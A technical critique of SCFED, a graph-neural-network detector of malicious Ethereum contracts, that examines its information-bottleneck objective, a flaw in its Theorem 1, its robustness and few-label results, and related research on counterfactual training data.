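The bottleneck doesn't stop the detector from relying on an irrelevant cue. If the compiler setting matched the label in every training example, keeping either bit would give the same result. With real contracts, a cue that is always the same could even incur a smaller penalty than the attack code, which varies between attacks.

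Wu and colleagues applied the principle to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They limited the information that passes along edges at every layer, and report accuracy gains of up to 34% when an attacker alters the graph. A simpler version, which adds the objective to an ordinary graph network, helps less. In *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy* (2023), it improved results on attacked graphs but didn't properly remove the noise from the attacker's edges, because each layer mixes information from neighbouring nodes and spreads the noise before the objective can limit it.

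SCFED is closer to the method in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020). That method selects a subgraph, predicts the label from that subgraph alone, and penalizes the information it shares with the whole graph. The graph is fixed, so the only way to reduce the shared information is to keep less of the graph in the subgraph.

SCFED instead penalizes I(Z_S; Z_G), the information shared by the embeddings of S and the whole graph, and uses both embeddings to classify the graph. Training can change both embeddings, so in the toy contract, Z_S could keep the attack bit while Z_G kept only the compiler bit. The penalty would then be zero because the embeddings would share no information, even though half of the classifier's input would be noise. This split is unlikely because SCFED uses the same encoder for S and the whole graph, but the penalty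 does not prevent it.

If Z_G lost no information about the graph, SCFED's penalty would be equivalent to penalizing the information Z_S keeps about the graph. But S comes from the graph, so it can add information about the label only if Z_G has lost that information. This loss is plausible, because Z_G compresses thousands of instructions into eight numbers, and ordinary code may obscure the attack. Encoding S separately could preserve the information, which is probably the best argument for SCFED's design.

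### Estimating shared information with a second network

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the probability of every combination of values, which is unknown for learned embeddings. SCFED therefore uses MINE, the estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced. MINE trains a second network, T, to give each pair of embeddings a score. In a true pair, Z_S and Z_G come from the same contract. In a shuffled pair, they come from different contracts. The estimate is

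average of T over true pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

If the embeddings share no information, true and shuffled pairs look alike and T cannot separate them. Suppose each embedding is a copy of the same fair bit. True pairs always match, while shuffled pairs match half the time. If T scores matches 1 and mismatches −1, the estimate is 0.82 bits. With scores of 3 and −3, it is 0.996 bits. No scores can push the estimate above the true value of 1 bit, but poor scores can make it much too low. If T scores every pair zero, the estimate is zero. If T scores matches −1 and mismatches 1, the estimate is −2.07 bits, although real mutual information is never negative.

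Training alternates between two loops, as in the method of Yu and colleagues. The inner loop holds the detector fixed and trains T to raise the estimate, which brings it closer to the true value. The outer loop holds T fixed and trains the detector to lower the estimate along with its other losses. This changes the embeddings, so T needs more training. *SEASONED* lists 50 passes through the data for the outer loop and 100 for the inner one.

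The printed loss omits the term for shuffled pairs in MINE's estimate, leaving only T's output for Z_S and Z_G. Adding 5 to all of T's scores would therefore raise the printed loss by 5 but leave MINE's estimate unchanged. The formula is probably shorthand, and anyone reproducing SCFED should use the full estimate.

A more serious problem is that MINE gives a lower bound. If the estimate falls from 0.9 bits to 0.2, the embeddings may share less information, or they may share just as much in a form that T fails to detect. For this reason, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, consider lower bounds unsuitable for reducing mutual information and propose an upper bound. However, when the probabilities are unknown, their bound relies on a learned approximation and holds only if the approximation is good enough. Theorem 2 in *SEASONED* claims that reducing the estimate reduces the mutual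 information, but this requires T to remain accurate throughout training.

Small datasets make this harder. MINE's guarantee applies to averages over all possible contracts, and with only 20 contracts, T could memorize the true pairs and overestimate the mutual information between their members. In the analysis by Belghazi and colleagues, halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many samples. Unlabelled contracts could supply more pairs, because the estimator doesn't use labels.

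Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2022) had these difficulties in *BrainIB* when diagnosing depression and autism from brain scans. They tested the method of Yu and colleagues on two datasets of over 1,000 people each. MINE's estimates were unstable during training and sometimes negative. The method was 57.7% accurate for depression and 62.7% for autism, compared with 60.8% and 64.4% for an ordinary network of the same type. The difference for autism is well within the variation between test runs, but neither result shows a benefit.

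BrainIB itself calculates shared information from the similarities between embeddings, without a second network. It reached 70.0% and 70.2%, compared with 65.4% and 67.9% for an ordinary network with the same type of encoder. BrainIB also pools the nodes differently, so the better estimate may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the results suggest that a bottleneck can help or harm a classifier depending on its implementation.

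### A gap in Theorem 1

*SEASONED* defines an ideal objective for its detector to maximize. The first term, I(Z_G; Y), is what the whole graph reveals about the label. The second, I(Z_S; Y | Z_G), is what S adds to that. The objective adds these two and subtracts a third, I(Z_S; Z_G | Y), which is what the two embeddings share apart from the label. The paper considers this too difficult to calculate, so SCFED is meant to maximize a simpler objective:

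I(Z_M; Y) − I(Z_S; Z_G)

Z_M is the average of the two embeddings. Theorem 1 claims that the simpler objective is never greater than the ideal one, and that maximizing the simpler one therefore maximizes the ideal one. The following check and its examples are not from the paper.

Most of the proof is sound. Averaging cannot add information, so Z_M reveals no more about the label than the two embeddings do together. What they reveal together is exactly the sum of the first two terms of the ideal objective. But the last step replaces I(Z_S; Z_G) with I(Z_S; Z_G | Y), and this is valid only if

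I(Z_S; Z_G) ≥ I(Z_S; Z_G | Y)

The proof takes this for granted, but knowing the label can increase what two embeddings reveal about each other. Suppose Z_S and Z_G are independent fair bits, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit reveals anything about the other, so I(Z_S; Z_G) is zero. Once Y is known, either bit determines the other, so I(Z_S; Z_G | Y) is 1. The last step of the proof then reads

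0 + 1 − 0 ≤ 0 + 1 − 1

or 1 ≤ 0. The theorem itself fails too, because the average of the two bits is 0.5 exactly when they differ and so still reveals Y.

The required inequality holds exactly when the two embeddings together reveal no more about the label than the sum of what each reveals alone. This is true, for example, if either embedding determines the label by itself. SCFED's counterfactual loss trains S to do this, so the inequality may well hold for a successfully trained detector, but the theorem would need to include it as an assumption.

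Even with that assumption, raising a lower bound is not the same as maximizing the quantity above it. Here are three possible detectors for a label that is a fair bit:

| Z_S | Z_G | Simpler objective | Ideal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the label | Copy of the label | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | Label with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fair bit | Fair bit whose exclusive-or with Z_S is the label | 1 | 0 |

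The two objectives rank these detectors in opposite orders. The first two detectors satisfy the inequality, so the simpler objective is a lower bound on the ideal one for both. But moving from the first to the second raises the bound from 0 to 0.53 and lowers the ideal objective from 1 to 0.53. The simpler objective scores a detector that is wrong 10% of the time above a perfect one, because both of the perfect detector's embeddings contain the label.

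### A conflict between the losses

The preference for the worse detector points to a conflict in SCFED's training, which the paper also doesn't discuss. If Z_S and Z_G each determine the label, anyone who knows one embedding can work out the label and so learns at least that much about the other. The embeddings must therefore share at least the label's entropy. With 359 malicious and 1,196 benign contracts, this is

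−0.231 · log₂(0.231) − 0.769 · log₂(0.769) ≈ 0.78 bits

0.78 bits is about 0.54 in natural-log units. At SCFED's weight of 0.5, an accurate estimate would add at least 0.27 to the loss, even if the detector classified every contract perfectly and its embeddings had nothing else in common. A malicious contract with a final score of about 0.76 has a classification loss of the same size.

Training can avoid this penalty by removing information about the label from one of the embeddings. Removing it from Z_S would increase the counterfactual loss, since S could no longer get the right score for every contract. Removing it from Z_G would mean that S determines the verdict, which would bring SCFED closer to the method of Yu and colleagues but defeat the stated aim of learning from both. Training could also encode the shared information in a form that T can't detect, which would lower the loss without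 making the embeddings more independent.

*SEASONED* argues that independence makes Z_S reflect the attack rather than the details of a particular contract. But complete independence would be undesirable. Zheng and colleagues make this point about another method, whose estimate of the information shared by a subgraph and its graph fell almost to zero. They call this highly unrealistic, because a subgraph that shares no information with its graph contains nothing meaningful from it.

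The ideal objective avoids the conflict because it penalizes only the information the embeddings share beyond the label. MINE could estimate this separately for malicious and benign contracts, comparing each contract only with others in its class, and then take a weighted average. Both embeddings could then contain the label without penalty, although each estimate would use fewer contracts.

In the paper's tests, classification was most accurate when the mutual information loss had a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. This suggests that the loss is useful in moderation, but the tests don't show why. It might filter out noise as intended, or it might make the detector less likely to memorize its training data, as many other penalties do.

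The theory doesn't settle whether the explanations improve the detector, so experiments need to compare detectors with the same encoder and training data, removing one loss at a time. A further experiment would replace S with the same number of randomly chosen edges. If the detector still improved, the benefit would come from training on incomplete graphs, not from the explanations.

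## Tests of robustness and of learning from few examples

*SEASONED* includes such a comparison, since one of its baselines is a relational graph convolutional network (RGCN) with the same type of encoder as SCFED and the same contract graphs as input. The RGCN does not select a factual subgraph and is trained only to classify. Any consistent difference between the two detectors should therefore come from what SCFED adds.

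### Detection under ordinary conditions

The 359 malicious contracts come from five public databases and were used in attacks between June 2016 and January 2025. The researchers left out general fraud, such as phishing and Ponzi schemes. They divided the malicious contracts and the 1,196 benign ones into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
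|---|---|---|---|
| Forta | 0.886 | 0.594 | 0.711 |
| Skyeye | 0.945 | 0.929 | 0.937 |
| LookAhead | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| GCN | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| GAT | 0.955 | 0.892 | 0.911 |
| GIN | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| RGCN | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| SCFED | 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Here precision is the share of flagged contracts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious contracts that the detector flags. Forta, Skyeye and LookAhead are earlier detectors that use statistics such as instruction frequencies and numbers of function calls. GCN, GAT and GIN are common graph networks that, unlike RGCN, do not use separate weights for control, data and effect edges. (RGCN's F1 should be about 0.996 if its precision really was 1.0.)

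On ordinary test data, the explanations make almost no difference to detection. SCFED missed about one of the 359 malicious contracts and RGCN about three. Most of SCFED's improvement over the other graph networks comes from treating the three types of edge separately, which RGCN also does.

Analysts could also still see false alarms despite SCFED's perfect precision on this dataset. Malicious contracts make up 23% of the dataset but a tiny share of deployed contracts. In *LookAhead*, Ren, Tu and colleagues (2024) counted 417,300 contracts deployed on Ethereum through ordinary transactions in a single year. They found only 109 attack contracts on Ethereum over nearly four years, or about 29 a year. Their detector had a false positive rate of 0.15%, which would produce about 626 false alarms a year, more than 20 for every known attack contract. SCFED raised no false alarms on 1,196 benign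 contracts, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.25% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year.

### Altered graphs and wrong labels

The robustness tests cover padding, labelling mistakes and deliberate changes to a contract's structure. To simulate padding, the researchers added nodes to each graph and connected them to existing nodes at random. For labelling mistakes, they changed labels in the training data but not in the test data. For structural changes, they used an existing algorithm that looks for the edges whose addition or removal is most likely to mislead a detector.

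| Change | RGCN recall | SCFED recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more nodes, 5 edges each | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% more nodes, 10 edges each | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 30% of labels flipped | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 50% of labels flipped | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 70% of labels flipped | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1% of edges changed | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 3% of edges changed | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 5% of edges changed | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Both detectors had a precision of 1.0 in every row, so all the damage took the form of missed attacks.

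SCFED's recall stayed at 0.99 at every level of padding the researchers tested. For a contract the size of the Harvest reconstruction, the heaviest padding adds 1,602 nodes and 16,020 edges. But these edges are random, unlike those in compiled code, where an addition takes two inputs and a jump leads to a jump destination. The padding may therefore affect SCFED less than idle code that a programmer wrote and compiled would.

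The paper illustrates the effect on S with its two smallest malicious contracts. In the worst case, 113 of the 472 added nodes (24%) ended up in S. But each added node in this illustration had only one edge, and a node with ten edges would have ten chances to end up in S.

The structural changes did far more damage. Changing 1% of the edges, or 20 edges in a graph of 2,000, made RGCN miss 43% of the malicious contracts and SCFED 11%. At 5%, SCFED missed about half. SCFED is clearly more robust than RGCN, but its robustness is limited.

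The paper says the researchers flipped the labels of a random share of the training contracts, but the results are hard to reconcile with that description. If they had flipped half the labels in both classes, the labels would have been random, and no detector could have learned from them. Yet at that share RGCN found 67% of the malicious contracts with no false alarms. With 70% flipped, most benign contracts would have been labeled "malicious", and a detector should have learned to flag benign contracts.

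The numbers make more sense if the researchers changed only malicious labels to benign. But the results would then depend on the choice of threshold. With 70% of the malicious labels changed, a detector whose scores matched the labels on average would give each malicious contract a score of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag none of them, even if it ranked every malicious contract above every benign one. A lower threshold would fix this. So the difference between 0.41 and 0.20 might mean only that more of SCFED's scores were above 0.5. AUROC would have been a better measure because it doesn't need a threshold.

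### Which loss makes the difference

The researchers repeated the heaviest tests with one loss removed at a time. The table gives recall, with RGCN added for comparison.

| Version | 100% more nodes | 70% of labels flipped | 5% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SCFED | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Without the sparsity loss | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Without the counterfactual loss | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
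| Without the mutual information loss | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| RGCN | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

*SEASONED* attributes its robustness to the mutual information loss and the quality of its explanations to the other two losses. The table only partly supports this. Removing the mutual information loss reduces robustness the most, but removing the counterfactual loss also eliminates most of the advantage over RGCN on added nodes and changed edges.

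The mutual information loss and the counterfactual loss each achieve little without the other. On changed edges, SCFED without the mutual information loss does worse than RGCN, and without the counterfactual loss it does only slightly better. With both, recall nearly doubles. This result supports the paper's main claim better than the paper's own interpretation does, because the counterfactual loss is the one that makes the classification depend on S.

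The result for the sparsity loss is harder to reconcile with the claim. Removing this loss makes S 78% larger but hardly changes robustness. If SCFED withstood padding because S left out irrelevant code, a much larger S should have given less protection.

Another possible explanation is that training on incomplete graphs prepares SCFED's encoder for altered ones, whether or not the cuts are meaningful. This can't be the whole reason, because the version without the mutual information loss also trains on S and R and gains almost nothing. Perhaps that loss makes the embeddings of S and the whole graph rely on different features, so that a change that spoils one leaves the other usable. In that case, averaging two ordinary networks trained to rely on different features might protect a detector just as well, without producing any explanations.

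### Whether the attack took the whole detector into account

The paper doesn't specify which detector the edge-changing algorithm was designed to mislead. If the researchers aimed it at an ordinary graph network and then gave SCFED the altered graphs, they measured only whether an attack on one detector also works on another. RGCN would naturally do worse than SCFED if the ordinary network resembled RGCN.

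Even if they aimed the algorithm at SCFED, it may have had trouble finding the best changes. Algorithms of this type estimate how a small change to each edge would affect the score. These estimates are unreliable for SCFED because it puts each edge entirely in S or R and may do so partly at random. An attack can therefore fail even when effective changes exist. A convincing test would use an attack adapted to the complete detector, including the way it selects S.

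The paper assumes that attackers don't know how the detector works and can influence the graph only by editing their source code. Under this assumption, a general-purpose attack is a reasonable test. But the researchers have published the design and the code, so a defender who adopted SCFED could not rely on attackers' ignorance.

The test may be too severe in another respect, because the algorithm edits the graph directly and many of the resulting graphs would not correspond to any working program. The recall of 0.51 therefore does not estimate how many disguised attacks SCFED would catch. Estimating that would require altered contracts that compile and still carry out their attacks.

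### Fewer contracts and newer contracts

To test learning from few examples, the researchers trained each detector on 20 to 50 randomly chosen contracts, and separately on 10% of the dataset (about 155 contracts). They chose this 10% either at random or by taking the earliest-deployed contracts.

| Training contracts | RGCN precision | RGCN recall | RGCN F1 | SCFED precision | SCFED recall | SCFED F1 |
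|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 30 at random | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 40 at random | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 50 at random | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10% at random | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Oldest 10% | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Trained on 50 contracts, SCFED has an F1 of 0.98 and RGCN 0.64. RGCN also reaches 0.98 with about 155. SCFED therefore needs roughly 100 fewer labeled contracts, about 24 of them malicious if the samples resemble the dataset. This would matter little on Ethereum, where public databases already list hundreds of attack contracts, but it could help a great deal with a new blockchain or a new type of attack with only a dozen known examples.

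SCFED's recall rises from 0.52 to 0.91 when the training set grows from 30 contracts to 40. On average, ten more random contracts include only two or three malicious ones. A random sample of 40 could easily contain six malicious contracts or twelve, so the result may depend heavily on which contracts are drawn. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between samples. It also doesn't mention removing near-identical contracts, which attackers sometimes deploy in series. If some remain, a small random sample could contain close copies of many test contracts.

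RGCN's low recall and high precision suggest that it may have labelled too few contracts positive rather than failed to distinguish the classes. With 50 contracts, each pass through the data provides very little training signal, and RGCN has only one classification loss per contract, while SCFED has several additional losses. Training RGCN for longer or lowering its threshold might close part of the gap. The paper reports neither, and it reports no ablation for small training sets. The robustness ablations can't substitute for one, because a loss that helps against altered edges need not help with scarce labels. The results therefore don't show whether SCFED needs fewer labels because of the explanations, the mutual information loss or more effective training in general.

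Training on the oldest contracts tests whether a detector copes with change over time. SCFED's F1 is 0.93 and RGCN's is 0.64. SCFED scored higher only because it raised fewer false alarms on newer harmless code. It raised about one false alarm for every seven correct alerts, while RGCN raised slightly more than one for each correct alert. RGCN found all the malicious contracts and SCFED found 99%, so the F1 scores don't support the claim in *SEASONED* that SCFED recognizes new attacks better.

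This advantage is still useful, since false alarms waste analysts' time, but it shrinks with more training data. When the researchers trained on the oldest 20%, RGCN's F1 rose to 0.97 and SCFED's to 0.98. The proportion of malicious contracts among the oldest 10%, which the paper doesn't report, could explain part of the earlier gap, because a detector trained on unusually many malicious contracts would tend to flag too much.

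### Feeding counterfactuals back into training

*Counterfactual Training* offers clearer evidence that counterfactuals can improve robustness, because it separates two ways of using them. During training, it repeatedly selects some inputs and searches for a counterfactual of each, much as Wachter and colleagues do. It trains the model to give the original label to a point from early in the search, before any feature has changed by more than a small limit. It also trains the model to rate a real example of the target class as more typical of that class than the finished counterfactual.

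The detector with the score 2a + b − 4 flags the input (3, 1), and the nearest point on its boundary is (1.8, 0.4). If the limit is 0.1, the early point is (2.9, 0.95), and the detector learns to keep flagging it. The finished counterfactual lies just past (1.8, 0.4). If real harmless inputs cluster around (0.5, 0.5), the detector learns that a point so close to the old boundary is a poor example of a harmless input. Later searches must then go further to find a convincing one.

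The researchers tested the method on four artificial datasets, four tables of census, housing and credit data, and a collection of handwritten digits. They altered the test inputs slightly to cause mistakes. On some of the real datasets, the accuracy of a conventionally trained network fell almost to zero as the alterations grew, while the network trained with counterfactuals remained much more accurate. On the artificial datasets, the alterations hardly affected either network.

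The paper acknowledges that a network with no protection is an easy baseline to beat, and its ablation is more informative. Using only the early points, which amounts to a form of ordinary adversarial training, made the network more robust, as did using only the finished counterfactuals. Using both worked best, so the finished counterfactuals added robustness that adversarial examples alone did not. However, the paper doesn't compare its method with the strongest existing defences.

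But the method also reduced the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual, from 99% to 68% on the Adult census data and from 100% to 72% on data about credit card defaults. Some of this drop is intended, since the training eliminates easy but implausible counterfactuals. On another credit dataset, the method substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The trained model gains this robustness without outputting explanations. It is less clear how well the method would work for contracts, because the method depends on small numerical changes, and an edge in a contract's graph is either present or absent.

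### Training a network to ignore the rest

Explanations can also guide training by marking what a network should ignore. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, added a penalty to the classification loss:

L = L_CL + λ · (sum of g_v² over the nodes v outside the explanation)

Here g_v measures how sensitive the network's output is to node v. If a molecule's explanation is a particular group of atoms, a penalty applies whenever small changes to other atoms would affect the network's prediction.

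Zhang and colleagues used this method to judge explanations by their usefulness. They sorted graphs by a property such as molecular weight, trained a network on one quarter and tested it on the other three quarters. An explanation's score is the relative improvement over the same network without guidance, so raising accuracy from 70% to 77% gives a score of 10%.

Zhang and colleagues first used correct explanations, which they knew from how they had built the artificial graphs or obtained from experts on molecules. With one type of network, the reported improvements ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. With another type, correct explanations worsened the results for two of the four training sets of one molecule collection. They suggest that the experts' annotations may have left out some useful evidence, or that the guidance may not suit how this network combines information.

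On a collection of mutagenic and harmless molecules, explanations from most of the eight post hoc explainers improved the network, but by much less than the correct explanations did. One explainer made it worse for two of the four training sets. On artificial graphs where the correct explanation was a triangle, most explainers had no effect. The researchers had reduced each explainer's output to one common pattern, often a path of three nodes, which matched so much of every graph that nothing was left to ignore.

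The improvements are probably smaller than the scores, because Zhang and colleagues report only the best result from the three test quarters. A network that gained 5% on one quarter and lost 5% on each of the other two would score 5%.

Still, the study qualifies the argument in *SEASONED* that post hoc explainers cannot improve a detector, because the owner of a finished detector can use its explanations to train a second one. The accuracy of the explanations matters more, since an inaccurate one trains the new network to ignore real evidence. The same could happen within SCFED if S left out part of an attack.

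### Counterfactuals written by people

Researchers have tested a similar idea on text, using counterfactuals written by people. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite film reviews to express the opposite sentiment, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. The film's genre stays the same in both versions, so a classifier trained on both can no longer use genre to predict sentiment.

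The researchers trained a small neural network on the original reviews, the rewritten ones or both. The table shows its accuracy.

| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained on the original reviews was barely better than chance on the rewritten ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the workers left alone. Training on both versions fixed this. However, the combined training set was twice as large, and the same group of workers rewrote both the training and test reviews, so the table doesn't show how the network would perform on other kinds of text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) later reported in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that such training appears to help on text from other sources, and they used a simple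 linear model to investigate why.

Other researchers did not always find this benefit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites a study in which the rewritten examples did not improve generalization on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In another study, on answering questions, rewritten examples helped only if they were much cheaper to produce than new ones. Kaushik's workers spent about five minutes on each review, so rewriting may not be much cheaper.

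Joshi and He attribute the failures to incomplete edits, which can lead a classifier to ignore real evidence that the edits left unchanged. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza, and the sentence "The two children are eating" is true of it. A worker makes the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children is the same in both versions, so a classifier trained on both can learn to ignore numbers. It may then label "The three children are eating" as true.

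Because of this effect, the classifier in their linear model makes larger errors than one trained without any edits if the edits alter less than about 77% of the real evidence, measured by its strength. They found the same pattern in real data, using training sets of 1,400 examples. A classifier trained on edits that insert words was 79% accurate on other insertions, compared with 75% for one trained on ordinary examples. On edits that involve negation, it was 55% accurate, compared with 69%. Training on a wider variety of edits improved accuracy on a different dataset.

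Joshi and He also note that counterfactual data helps most when there are few examples and that its advantage levels off as the dataset grows. *SEASONED*'s results follow a similar pattern, with a large gap at 50 contracts and almost none at 155. This could be a coincidence, but SCFED trains on something like counterfactual data. For each malicious contract, it scores the remainder R and learns to classify it as harmless, just as Kaushik's classifier learns the opposite label for a rewritten review.

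R can also be an incomplete edit, for example when S includes only one of two attack routines and SCFED learns to ignore the other. A person editing the contract could notice that the remaining code was still dangerous, but SCFED cannot check this.

### Who decides the new label

More recent studies let language models write the counterfactuals, which is much cheaper than paying people. One of them, *Macro* (2026), is close to the self-generated explanations of language models. It improves a language model's counterfactuals with preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better outputs over worse ones. It then adds them to a classifier's training data, with the language model's own verdicts as labels. This improved accuracy on two datasets, while counterfactuals from a competing method lowered accuracy on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%.

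The benefits also depend on the task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers with added counterfactuals from language models, then tested them on counterfactuals written by people. The added data generally helped classifiers identify the topic of a text. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, the added data consistently made the classifier worse in English, although training in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

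*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examined a task in which a review can praise one thing, such as a restaurant's food, and criticize another, such as its service. Adding counterfactuals that had passed the paper's checks raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. As with SCFED, the gain was much smaller on ordinary test data, where accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.4%. Swapping words using a dictionary slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary data, to 86.8%.

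All these methods train on altered inputs, but they differ in what justifies the labels:

| Altered input | Label in training | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| A person's rewrite of a review | Opposite sentiment | The writer's judgement |
| A language model's rewrite | The model's verdict on it | The model's judgement |
| An early point in a counterfactual search | Original label | The change is very small |
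| The remainder of a malicious contract | Harmless | An assumption that S contained the whole attack |

A person who rewrites a review contributes knowledge of language that the original labels don't contain. A language model contributes some of this knowledge from its earlier training, though its labels can be wrong. SCFED starts without this knowledge. With 50 training contracts, it must learn what an attack looks like from about 12 malicious examples, and its remainders are only as reliable as what it has learned from them. The success of human-written counterfactuals is therefore weak evidence that SCFED's own will help, especially when labels are scarce and its early choices of S are most likely to be wrong.
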